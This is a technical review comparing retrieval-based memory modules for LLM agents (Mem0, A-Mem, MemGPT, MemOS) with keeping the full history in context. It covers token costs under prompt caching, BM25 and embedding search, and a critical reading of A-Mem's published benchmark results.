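# Retrieval-based memory modules for LLM agents: their costs and trade-offs compared with keeping the history in context

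## How an agent's history reaches the model

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step of a task, such as running a command, searching a database or replying to a user, and ordinary software carries out that step. A conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so past events can affect the agent's next step only if the software puts some record of them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The software can include the whole record of past turns, tool calls and results, called the in-context history. Or it can use a memory module, which stores records of past interaction outside the model and returns a few of them to the prompt when they are relevant to a question. Examples include A-Mem, which keeps linked notes, and MemOS, which manages memory the way an operating system manages its resources.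 The two approaches differ in price, speed and accuracy.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex builds a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If the output requests a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call, and a single user request can set off hundreds of them. If the user then asks for a change to the diagram, Codex appends that message to everything that came before and the cycle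 starts again.

Codex sends its full history with each request because its requests are stateless, meaning the server does not need to keep anything from the previous one. OpenAI lets clients refer to a stored response instead, but Codex does not use this option, partly to support customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. The option would reduce little besides network traffic, since the model still needs the earlier text as input.

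### What a growing prompt costs

Models process text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic offers windows of 200,000 or one million tokens and warns that accuracy declines as a prompt gets longer.

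Resending the history uses many input tokens long before an agent reaches such a limit. If every turn of a conversation adds 1,000 tokens and needs one model call, the first call sends 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000. After n turns, the total is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2. That is 55,000 input tokens after ten turns and 210,000 after twenty, so doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the total.

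Within each call, the model has to process all of the input, a phase known as prefill, before it can produce its first output token. The attention mechanism relates each token to every earlier one, so the computation needed for prefill also grows quadratically with the length of the history, according to *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the load that memory modules put on computing hardware.

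Prompt caching reduces both. During prefill, the model computes intermediate attention results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The saved results are called the KV cache. If the provider keeps this cache after the call ends, the next call can reuse it if its prompt begins in exactly the same way. OpenAI requires the entire reused beginning, the prefix, to match, so nothing after the first changed token can be reused. An agent loop that only appends to its prompt meets this condition because each old prompt is a prefix of the new one. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the first request writes everything to the cache, and the second reads that back and writes only the latest reply and the new user message.

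On most of both companies' current models, reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price at the shortest cache lifetime. If one ordinary input token costs one unit, each new turn in the conversation above costs 1,250 units, plus 100 units for every 1,000 old tokens that a call rereads.

| Turns | Length of the conversation (tokens) | Total input tokens | Cost with caching (units) |
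|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 210,000 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5,050,000 | 620,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 20,100,000 | 2,240,000 |

At 200 turns, caching cuts the bill by a factor of nine. The bill still grows faster than the number of turns, because the provider charges for the cached tokens again at every call. Going from 100 to 200 turns multiplies it by 3.6. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear rather than quadratic, which is true of the work of processing new tokens, because each token goes through prefill once. The effect on the bill depends on the discount for cached tokens, which has been increasing. It is 95% on several recent models and 97.5% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, where the 200 turns would cost about 750,000 units.

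Caches also expire. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes and OpenAI's is thirty. Longer lifetimes have a higher write price, and each use renews the shorter kind. If a user returns to the 100-turn conversation the next morning, the cache will probably be gone, and the next call will cost about 125,000 units for the old history instead of 10,000. For an assistant that people consult once a day, the advertised discount may hardly apply.

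The simplest remedy is to send less of the history. Truncation deletes part of it, usually the oldest part. A rolling window is continuous truncation, dropping the earliest messages as new ones arrive, and chat interfaces such as Anthropic's claude.ai can manage long conversations this way. Summarisation replaces the history with a shorter account of it. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and calls it compaction. Deleted text is gone from the prompt even if a later question depends on it, and a summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. All of these methods also reduce how much of the cache can be reused, because they change the early part of the prompt. A rolling window changes the first message at every turn, which leaves little to reuse beyond the fixed instructions.

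### Finding a record by meaning or by word

A memory module keeps old material outside the prompt and must later find the relevant part. Most modules build on two search methods. For example, suppose a store holds three records and a user asks, "Ideas for dinner tonight?"

| Stored record | BM25 score | Cosine similarity (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| I am vegetarian and avoid dairy | 0 | 0.96 |
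| My flight QX417 leaves on Friday | 0 | 0.00 |
| The dinner menu script crashed again | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The right-hand column comes from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a neural network trained to give similar texts nearby vectors. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) uses vectors of 1,536 numbers. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two-number vectors, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a first record at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The record about diet ranks first even though it shares no words with the question.

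BM25 uses no neural network. It looks for the words of the question in each record and adds up a weight for every match:

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL/A))

Here N is the number of records, n the number that contain the word, f the number of times it occurs in this record, L the record's length and A the average length. The constants k₁ and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long records get no advantage from their length. In the example, only "dinner" matches. It occurs once, in one of three records of equal length, so the second factor is 1 and the score is ln(2.67), or 0.98. BM25 therefore ranks the record about the crashed script first, although that record doesn't help with dinner.

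If the user asks "When does QX417 leave?", BM25 finds the flight easily because the code is an exact and rare match, whereas embedding search may confuse one flight code with another. But BM25 does not match "leave" with "leaves" unless the software reduces words to a common form. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), by Mem0, a company that sells a memory module, describes this problem in the company's own product, where questions with "attend" missed records with "attending" until its engineers normalised the verbs. Many modules now run both kinds of search and combine the scores.

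Both methods rank the records, and top-k retrieval returns the k highest-ranked ones. The embedding search above returns the diet record when k = 1 and adds the script record when k = 2. A larger k is more likely to include the needed record, but it also adds tokens and irrelevant records. Omri and colleagues cap retrieval at 10 records, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit use 20.

### The stages and families of memory modules

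Omri and colleagues divide a memory module's work into seven stages. Ingestion receives the stream of dialogue, tool calls and documents and cuts it into units, which may be single turns, fixed-size chunks or whole sessions. Construction turns each unit into records, either by simply indexing the raw text or by using one or more LLM calls to write out facts or summaries. Storage puts the records into a keyword index, a vector database, a graph or a combination of these. When a question arrives, retrieval selects records, prompt assembly adds them to the prompt next to the question, and generation produces the answer. Maintenance removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards old material throughout the module's lifetime, but Omri and colleagues find it weak or absent in many current systems.

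Ingestion, construction and storage form the write path, and retrieval and prompt assembly form the read path. Consolidation means merging, rewriting or deleting records that the module has already written. The model that creates the records (the writer) can differ from the model that answers from them (the reader). For example, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit use the small GPT-5-nano as writer and the larger GPT-5-mini as reader.

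The read path closely resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an older technique that fetches passages from a document collection to support an answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* that the two differ in the write path. RAG typically reads from a fixed collection, while an agent's own activity keeps adding entries to its memory, and new entries sometimes contradict old ones.

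Omri and colleagues sort ten systems into four families by how much each uses an LLM to build and search the memory store. The first, long context, has no store. The model receives the entire history for every question, and comparisons use this as the full-context baseline. The second, flat retrieval, cuts the raw history into chunks and indexes them with BM25 or embeddings, without calling an LLM when writing to the store.

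In the third family, an LLM extracts structure from the history at fixed points. GraphRAG and HippoRAG v2 only add to their stores, while Mem0 and SimpleMem also consolidate theirs. GraphRAG builds a graph of entities and their relations, and retrieval starts from the closest matches and expands along the graph. HippoRAG v2 links passages, entities and facts, then spreads relevance outwards from the question's matches using a variant of PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. SimpleMem condenses a sliding window of dialogue into short entries and can search them in several rounds.

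In the fourth family, an LLM controls memory operations. Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, keeps a small core memory in the prompt and an archive outside it, and gives the model tools for reading and writing both. MIRIX routes new information to separate stores for events, facts, procedures and resources. A-Mem also belongs here under this scheme because an LLM revises its notes and the links between them.

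MemOS is not among the ten. Zhou and colleagues, two of whom work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, classify by the form of the data instead. They class MemOS, A-Mem and Letta as hybrids that combine several kinds of record. The families are therefore a rough guide. In practice, the systems differ in how many LLM calls they make and whether those calls fall on the write path, which may run while nobody is waiting, or on the read path, where a user is usually waiting.

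### Mem0 as a worked case

Mem0's original design (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example of extraction. It processes messages in pairs, normally one from the user and the reply. Each pair goes into a prompt with a running summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before the pair. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini in the paper's experiments, then lists the facts worth keeping from the new pair. The summary and earlier messages provide the context needed to identify who "she" is or which trip "it" refers to.

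Mem0 then embeds each new fact, retrieves the ten most similar records in the store, and sends the fact and these records to the LLM, which picks one of four operations. ADD stores a fact that has no equivalent yet. UPDATE adds detail to an existing record, for example by replacing "likes Thai food" with "likes Thai food, above all pad thai". DELETE removes a record that the new fact contradicts. In the published pseudocode, DELETE does not store the new fact, which would need a separate ADD. The fourth operation leaves the store unchanged.

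Mem0 embeds each question and retrieves the nearest stored facts with their timestamps. The model that answers the question is instructed to prefer the most recent record when two conflict. Chhikara and colleagues also built a variant that stores entities and relations as a graph. It marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them, so that it can still answer questions about the past.

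In April 2026, Mem0 removed UPDATE and DELETE from its product. The company says that overwriting sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and that deletion sometimes removed information a later question needed. The new version makes a single LLM call per input and only adds facts. *Platform*, Mem0's migration guide for customers, gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. The old design could overwrite or delete the first city, while the new one keeps both facts with their dates and relies on ranking at retrieval time to return the current one. Keeping both makes the store grow faster. Published results for "Mem0" may therefore refer to either of two rather different systems. Omri and colleagues still described the older one in June 2026.

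### The tests and their judges

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from three benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations between two people about their daily lives, spread over many sessions, with about 200 questions on each. The questions fall into five categories. Single-hop questions need one fact, multi-hop questions need several, and temporal questions concern dates and order. The other two categories are open-domain questions and questions that the conversation doesn't answer. Chhikara and colleagues report no results for the last category because they had no reference answers for it.

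LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. It tests whether a system can extract single facts, reason across sessions, reason about time, handle facts that change, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench converts long-context tasks into chunks that an agent receives one after another. It tests accurate retrieval, test-time learning (such as picking up a labelling scheme from examples), long-range understanding (such as summarising a novel), and selective forgetting (where later facts override earlier ones).

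| Benchmark | Length of each history (tokens) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 16,000 or 26,000, depending on the count | about 200 for each of 10 conversations |
| LongMemEval | about 102,000 | 500, one for each history |
| MemoryAgentBench | 103,000 to 1.44 million (averages by dataset) | varies by dataset |
| LongMemEval version within MemoryAgentBench | about 360,000 | 60 for each of 5 histories |

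The two figures for LoCoMo are a mean of 15,966 tokens, counted by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, and 26,000, given by Chhikara and colleagues. By either count, a current context window can hold a whole conversation many times over, so LoCoMo puts little strain on the full-context baseline. The last row of the table also needs some care, because a module in standard LongMemEval builds a store and answers one question from it, while in the MemoryAgentBench version it answers sixty. The same construction cost is therefore much lower per question in the MemoryAgentBench version, and accuracy figures from the two versions are not comparable.

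Most of these studies use another LLM to mark the answers. The older method is to count shared words, for example with the F1 score, which balances the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Chhikara and colleagues object that F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In their example, the reference is "Alice was born in March". The wrong answer "Alice is born in July" shares three of its five words with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.6, while the correct answer "March" would get only 0.33. An LLM judge instead receives the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or wrong.

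Judges also have weaknesses. Chhikara and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to mark generously and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic as the gold answer", which, read literally, would pass some wrong answers. Verdicts also vary from run to run, so Chhikara and colleagues average ten runs, and Mem0 attaches a margin of one point to its 2026 scores. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit take the majority of three votes, partly to counter a model's bias toward its own output. But all three votes come from GPT-5-mini, which also wrote many of the answers, so voting will reduce random errors but not a bias that the votes share.

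## A-Mem: notes that a language model writes, links and rewrites

A-Mem keeps every message in its original wording, unlike Mem0's original design, which kept short facts and discarded the messages they came from. An LLM annotates each message and may revise those annotations when a related message arrives later. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system in February 2025, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted the paper later that year as *A-Mem* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

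A-Mem's design follows the Zettelkasten (German for "slip box"), a card index in which each card holds one idea and refers to related cards. These references replace fixed headings, so one card can belong to several groups.

### From message to linked note

A note in A-Mem has seven parts:

mₙ = {cₙ, tₙ, Kₙ, Gₙ, Xₙ, eₙ, Lₙ}

Here cₙ is the original text, tₙ the time, Kₙ a list of keywords, Gₙ a list of tags for broad categories, Xₙ a one-sentence description, eₙ an embedding and Lₙ the links to other notes. The software copies the text and the time. An LLM then writes the keywords, tags and description, following a fixed prompt P₁:

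Kₙ, Gₙ, Xₙ ← LLM(cₙ ‖ tₙ ‖ P₁)

The sign ‖ means that the software joins the pieces end to end. P₁ instructs the LLM to write at least three keywords and three tags, and to leave speakers' names and times out of the keywords. In an example from the paper, a man called Dave says he has taken up photography. The LLM's keywords for this message include "photography" and "scenery", and its tags include "hobby".

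An encoder, f, then turns all of this text into a single vector:

eₙ = f(cₙ ‖ Kₙ ‖ Gₙ ‖ Xₙ)

Finding the note later therefore depends partly on words that the LLM generated. The embedded text leaves out the time, so a question about October 2023 has to match the note on something else. The model that answers the question receives the date only if the search finds the note.

To find related notes, A-Mem computes the cosine similarity between the new note's embedding and that of every old note. The k old notes with the highest similarity become the neighbours, Nₙ. The LLM receives the new note, the neighbours and a second prompt, and chooses which neighbours to link:

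Lₙ ← LLM(mₙ ‖ Nₙ ‖ P₂)

The last step on the write path is what Xu and colleagues call memory evolution, a form of consolidation. For each neighbour mⱼ, the LLM decides whether to change the description, keywords and tags in the light of the new note:

mⱼ* ← LLM(mₙ ‖ Nₙ without mⱼ ‖ mⱼ ‖ P₃)

The revised note mⱼ* replaces mⱼ in the store.

The read path is much simpler. A-Mem embeds the question q with the same encoder, e_q = f(q), ranks all notes by cosine similarity to e_q, and puts the top k into the prompt. This takes no LLM call, so the agent's model has no part in choosing the notes.

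### One message followed through the system

The conference slides for *A-mem* (Xu, Liang and colleagues) show the process with two messages from a user. In the first, the user asks for help building a custom cache for a web application that should handle both memory and disk storage. In a later conversation, the user says the cache works well but uses a lot of memory in production, and asks for a rule that evicts the least recently used entries.

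Suppose that the store already holds a note on the first message (A) and two invented notes (B and C), and that k is 2. When the second message arrives, the first LLM call writes its keywords, tags and description. The software embeds the result and compares it with the three old notes. A and B are the nearest, so they go to the LLM with the new note. The LLM links the new note to A and revises A's description:

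| Old note | Original text | Description before | Description after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Request for a cache that handles memory and disk | User wants to build a cache for a web application | User built a cache for a web application, and it used too much memory in production |
| B | "Our server has 8 GB of memory" | Size of the user's server | Unchanged |
| C | "My flight QX417 leaves on Friday" | User's travel plans | Unchanged, and never sent to the LLM |

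A question about past problems in production can now match note A, although the original request mentions no problem. The original text of A is unchanged.

The number of LLM calls A-Mem makes for each message differs between the paper's formulas, its appendix and the released code. The formulas give one call for the annotations, one for the links and one for each neighbour, which makes four here and twelve when k is 10. In the appendix, a single evolution prompt updates the descriptions and tags of all the neighbours, so three calls would be enough. The released code makes two, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The first annotates the message, and the second chooses the links and rewrites the neighbours.

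For a conversation of 500 messages with k at 10, the three counts are 6,000, 1,500 and 1,000 calls. Someone who installs the library but estimates its cost from the formulas could therefore get a figure six times too high. Merging the steps also means that one malformed output can cause both the links and the revisions to be lost.

### The library as released

Xu and colleagues maintain one code repository for reproducing the paper's experiments and another for building agents. *A-mem*, a code review by the Commonplace knowledge-base project, examined one version of the agent-building repository and found several differences from the published design.

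In the library, evolution changes only a neighbour's description and tags, not its keywords. It stores links only in the new note, so they lead from newer notes to older ones. A search can therefore follow a link from the message about memory use to the original request for a cache, but not from the request to the message.

The published retrieval method does not use links. The library has one search function that matches this method and another that adds linked notes to the direct hits, up to k notes in total. With the first function, the system still does the work of creating links when it stores notes, but its searches don't use them.

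The library also keeps its notes in the running program's memory and resets the search index when it starts. The notes disappear when the program stops unless the surrounding application saves them. The library's README, *Agentic Memory*, nevertheless lists persistent storage as a feature.

### What rewriting puts at risk

A-Mem's rewriting is less destructive than the UPDATE operation that Mem0 abandoned, because it leaves the message itself intact. But the annotations affect which notes a search returns and go into the prompt alongside the message, so a poor revision can keep a search from returning a relevant note or give the reader a misleading account of it.

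Errors can also build up, because the LLM may be revising a description it has already revised, and a note on a common subject will be a neighbour of many new messages. The revised text then influences which notes become neighbours next time, so the same messages could produce different notes if they arrived in a different order.

These errors are hard to trace in the library. Each note has a field for its evolution history, but the *A-mem* review found that the code never records revisions there, so the previous description is lost. The code also does not immediately update the search index after rewriting a neighbour. Until the next rebuild, searches rank the neighbour by its old description but return it with the new one. In the example above, the question about problems in production might still miss note A.

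The quality of the revisions depends on the LLM. Mao and colleagues give an example from Mem0 in which the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The 8-billion-parameter version left the fact alone. They also traced which internal features of the models affect each memory operation, and found that in the larger model, A-Mem's rewriting call relied on a feature that also helps the model extract facts and ground answers in them. Mem0's choice among four operations did not rely on that feature. A model that can pick a sensible operation may therefore still write a bad description.

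A-Mem has no step that deletes notes or resolves contradictions, so an outdated message stays in the store beside the newer one, as in Mem0's current version. *Agentic Memory* advises users to review the generated connections periodically, which would be a lot of work if the agent wrote hundreds of notes a day.

### The original LoCoMo experiment

Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on LoCoMo with six models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, and two small models from each of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They compared it with the full-context baseline, which their tables call "LoCoMo", and with three other memory systems. The main measure was F1, the word-overlap score.

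The column headings in the early versions of the results table appear to be wrong. From left to right, they are single-hop, multi-hop, temporal, open-domain and adversarial (questions that the conversation does not answer). The README for the experiment code, also titled *Agentic Memory* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), lists LoCoMo's categories in the order multi-hop, temporal, open-domain, single-hop and adversarial. If the columns follow that order, every heading except the last is in the wrong place.

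The scores fit the README's order better, because under the printed headings A-Mem with GPT-4o-mini scores 45.9 on multi-hop questions and only 27.0 on single-hop ones, which should be easier. The table below uses the README's order.

| Category (printed heading) | GPT-4o-mini, full context | GPT-4o-mini, A-Mem | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop ("Single Hop") | 25.0 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
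| Temporal ("Multi Hop") | 18.4 | 45.9 | 9.1 | 39.4 |
| Open-domain ("Temporal") | 12.0 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Single-hop ("Open Domain") | 40.4 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial | 69.2 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| Mean of the five | 33.0 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 34.8 |
| Tokens per answer | 16,910 | 2,520 | 16,910 | 1,216 |

A-Mem won four of the five categories with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4o, using between a seventh and a fourteenth of the tokens. With the corrected labels, it at least doubled the baseline's score on temporal questions and gained two to five points on multi-hop questions. Xu and colleagues emphasise the doubled score but report it as a result on multi-hop questions.

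The temporal category also accounts for A-Mem's entire lead in the averages. Without it, full context is ahead by 3.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 6.0 with GPT-4o. With the full history, GPT-4o scored only half as much as GPT-4o-mini on temporal questions, although it is the stronger model. Some of the temporal gap may come from how the models phrased dates, because an answer such as "last Tuesday" gets no credit under F1 if the reference gives the same day as a calendar date.

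A-Mem did worst, relative to the baseline, on adversarial questions. One likely reason is that top-k retrieval always returns k notes, however poor the match, and notes that nearly match can make a wrong answer look supported. Xu and colleagues credit the GPT models' pre-trained knowledge for the baseline's strength on these questions and on those they label open-domain. That seems doubtful, because the questions are about what two particular people told each other.

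The choice of k may have favoured A-Mem. Xu and colleagues set it separately for each model and question category, using 40 or 50 for the GPT models and leaving it at 10 where A-Mem already had the best results. Questions put to a working agent do not come labelled by category. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, scores generally rose as k increased from 10 to 50, but they levelled off and sometimes fell at higher values.

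With the four small models, A-Mem beat full context in every category. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 23.6 on single-hop questions with A-Mem and 11.2 with full context. These models seem to have handled a 17,000-token prompt poorly, since the 3B version of Qwen2.5 scored below the 1.5B version in all five categories under full context. The results are good evidence that selecting notes helps a weak model, but they are little evidence about current models.

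Xu and colleagues also tested A-Mem on DialSim, a benchmark of long conversations among several people. A-Mem reached an F1 of 3.45 out of 100, against 2.55 for full context and 1.18 for MemGPT. They describe A-Mem's gain over full context as a 35% improvement, but it is less than one point, and all three systems failed on nearly everything by this measure.

### Removing links and rewriting

Xu and colleagues tested which steps matter by running A-Mem with GPT-4o-mini, first without evolution and then without evolution or links. The F1 scores below use the corrected labels.

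| Category | Neither | Links only | Links and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 9.7 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| Temporal | 24.6 | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Open-domain | 7.8 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Single-hop | 13.3 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial | 15.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

Linking and evolution each raised every score. Linking had the larger effect in most categories, while evolution helped most on temporal questions. Without evolution, A-Mem would have beaten full context only in the temporal category.

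It is puzzling that links tripled the score on single-hop questions, since an ordinary similarity search should often be enough to answer them. If retrieval followed the published method, a list of links could not change which notes it returned. The experiments may have used a search that follows links, in which case the full system might also have received more notes per question than the version without links. Removing the link step may also have disabled something else, since the prompt printed for link generation is about whether the note should "be evolved" and never mentions links. The ablation shows that the complete program worked better than the reduced ones, but it is weak evidence that the links were the cause.

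### What the token count leaves out

Xu and colleagues report that A-Mem cuts token use by 85 to 93%. Those percentages match the prompt lengths in the results table, which are 2,520 and 1,216 tokens for A-Mem and 16,910 for the full-context baseline. The table counts only the tokens needed to answer a question. It leaves out the tokens A-Mem uses earlier to annotate each message and compare it with its neighbours. The full-context baseline does no processing before the question, so its count is complete.

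The paper also reports that a "memory operation" uses about 1,200 tokens, costs less than $0.0003, and takes 5.4 seconds with GPT-4o-mini or 1.1 seconds with Llama 3.2 1B on a local GPU. It is unclear whether this means writing one note, because the prompt from which GPT-4o answers a question is also roughly 1,200 tokens long. If it does, a conversation of 500 messages would need 600,000 tokens before the first question, about as many as reading a 16,910-token history 35 times. It would also take 45 minutes with GPT-4o-mini, because each note has to be stored before the next one can link to it.

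LoCoMo has about 200 questions per conversation. Spread over those questions, construction would add 3,000 tokens to each answer, for a total of 5,520 with GPT-4o-mini, a third of the full-context figure. With ten questions, the total would be 62,520 tokens per answer, nearly four times the full-context figure. Independent researchers have since measured A-Mem's time and energy use.

### Searching a million notes

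The paper's scaling test has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues filled the store with between 1,000 and one million notes and measured its size and search time. They compared it with MemoryBank and ReadAgent, two of the systems from the LoCoMo experiment.

| Notes | Storage (MB) | A-Mem search (µs) | MemoryBank search (µs) | ReadAgent search (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 43.62 |
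| 10,000 | 14.65 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 484.45 |
| 100,000 | 146.48 | 1.40 | 0.78 | 6,682.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,464.84 | 3.70 | 1.91 | 120,069.68 |

The storage figures come to 1,536 bytes per note. The paper's encoder produces embeddings of 384 numbers, which take up exactly 1,536 bytes at four bytes each, so the figures seem to leave out the text, annotations and links.

The search times are also too short for the published method, which compares the question with every note. Reading 1.46 GB of vectors in 3.70 microseconds would require a memory bandwidth of about 400 terabytes per second, far more than any single GPU has. The test may have used an approximate index that checks only some of the notes, or timed only part of the search.

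Even so, vector search is unlikely to be A-Mem's bottleneck, because the LLM calls take much longer. At 5.4 seconds per note, writing a million notes one after another would take about two months.

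## MemOS: memory managed as an operating-system resource

MemOS, which the Shanghai company MemTensor developed with several universities, aims to manage three forms of memory in one system: text, saved KV caches and additions to the model's weights. A-Mem stores only text. MemOS is modeled on an operating system, which divides a computer's limited memory among programs and moves data between fast and slow storage. MemGPT applied part of this idea to language models two years earlier.

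### MemGPT and paging

Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has. The operating system keeps some of the program's data in fast RAM and the rest on disk, in blocks called pages. When the program needs a page not in RAM, the processor signals a page fault and the operating system fetches the page. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treats the context window as the RAM and databases outside it as the disk.

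MemGPT's prompt has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions, including a description of the memory functions. The second is the working context, a small block for key facts about the user and the agent, which the model edits through function calls. The third is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older ones. Outside the prompt, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps any other text the model decides to save.

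Suppose the context window holds 8,192 tokens, as GPT-4's did in the paper. When the prompt passes about 70% of that, or 5,700 tokens, the software adds a warning to the queue. The model can then copy important facts into the working context or the archive. When the window is full, the software removes about half a window's worth of messages and updates the summary to cover them. The removed messages stay in recall storage, where the model can search for them later. A function call can also request another model call immediately, so the model can run several searches before it replies.

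Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT by asking questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% without it, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 93.4% and 35.3%. Without MemGPT, the models had only a summary of the sessions. Each session had about a dozen messages, so at 50 tokens per message the full history was about 3,000 tokens and would have fitted into either model's context window. The test shows that searching the original messages works better than reading a summary, but it does not compare MemGPT with keeping the full history in context.

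Paging is also less reliable for a language model than for a computer. A page fault identifies the missing page, but a language model gets no such signal when a fact it needs is in the archive. It has to infer that the fact may be there and then search for it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls failures to do this "memory blindness". The opposite mistake, fetching irrelevant text, wastes part of the context window.

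### Text, activations and parameters

*Memory-Augmented Generation (MAG) in Large Language Models (Short Version)* (Li, Song and colleagues, May 2025) proposed MemOS without any experiments. A longer paper, *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, July 2025), developed the design and added tests. In MemGPT, the agent's model decides what to move in and out of the prompt, whereas MemOS gives most of these decisions to separate software and extends them to forms of memory other than text.

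| Kind of memory | Contents | Counterpart in a computer | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Passages, facts, graphs, prompt templates | Input/output buffer | Software adds it to the prompt |
| Activation | Mainly KV caches | Cache | Software loads it into the attention mechanism |
| Parameter | Model weights and add-on weights | Registers and microcode | It takes part in every calculation |

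A-Mem and Mem0 use plaintext memory. People can read, edit and delete it, but it takes up prompt tokens whenever the model uses it. Activation memory saves the model from processing the same text again. Parameter memory includes the original weights and small additions such as LoRA adapters, which are extra weights that developers train without changing the original ones. It needs no space in the prompt, but it takes a lot of computation to update and is hard to inspect. The comparison with registers is therefore loose, since a processor rewrites its registers constantly and parameters are the hardest of the three kinds of memory to change.

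### MemCubes and conversions between kinds

Li and colleagues call the basic unit of memory a MemCube. It consists of three groups of metadata and a payload, which can be text, a KV cache or a set of weight changes. The table shows what the metadata might look like for an invented record with the payload "Take the tablets twice a day, with food".

| Metadata group | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
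| Descriptive identifiers | Time, origin and type of the record | 12 March 2025; user's message; medical fact |
| Governance attributes | Permissions, lifespan, priority, sensitivity | Patient and care team may read; delete after two years; high priority; sensitive |
| Usage indicators | Frequency and recency of use, version history | 14 uses, last one yesterday; version 2, replacing "once a day" |

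The version history would let a user undo a bad revision, which A-Mem's library does not allow.

The usage indicators also help MemOS decide when to convert a record from one kind of memory to another. If many requests use the same text, the system can run it through the model once and save the resulting KV cache. If the text also stays unchanged across many tasks, the system can train an adapter on it, so the model can use the knowledge without the text in its prompt. MemOS can also turn a rarely used cache or outdated parameters back into plain text.

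These conversions differ greatly in difficulty. Saving a KV cache is exact, because the cache holds the same numbers the model would compute from the text. Training an adapter is inexact, because the model may learn a fact only partly, and Li and colleagues warn that local edits to parameters can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Recovering text from weights is harder still, unless the system has kept the text it trained them on. The papers describe the triggers for all these conversions in general terms, such as frequent use and stability, and give no thresholds.

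### One request from start to finish

In one example from Li and colleagues' longer paper, a patient asks to be reminded what the doctor advised about medication during a hospital stay last year.

MemReader turns the request into a structured query that specifies the task (retrieval), the period (last year), the topic (medication advice) and the context (the hospital stay). MemGovernance, the access-control component, checks whether this user may read the records.

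MemOperator then chooses how to search the store, MemVault, and picks out candidate records. It can filter by tag or date, rank by embedding similarity and follow links in a graph. Here it might keep only last year's records and rank them by similarity to "medication advice".

MemScheduler selects which candidate memories to use, and in what form, based on their similarity to the request, how often the system has used them, their age and their priority. In Li and colleagues' hypothetical example of a follow-up appointment, it loads recent consultation summaries as KV caches, diagnostic templates as parameters and lifestyle advice as text. The model uses what it receives to write its answer, but does not select which records to fetch.

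Finally, MemLifecycle updates the state of each record. A new record starts as "generated" and becomes "activated" when a later task uses it. The system can merge it with an overlapping record or archive it after a long period without use. Users can restore earlier versions and freeze important records, such as legal agreements.

### Why loading a KV cache saves time

When MemScheduler sends a record as text, it adds to the prefill time. If MemOS has already saved the keys and values for that text, it can load them instead. The model then processes only the new question, whose tokens attend to the loaded keys and values as if the text were in the prompt. With M tokens of memory and Q tokens of question, prefill falls from M + Q tokens to Q, a reduction of M/(M + Q), which is largest when the memory is long and the question is short.

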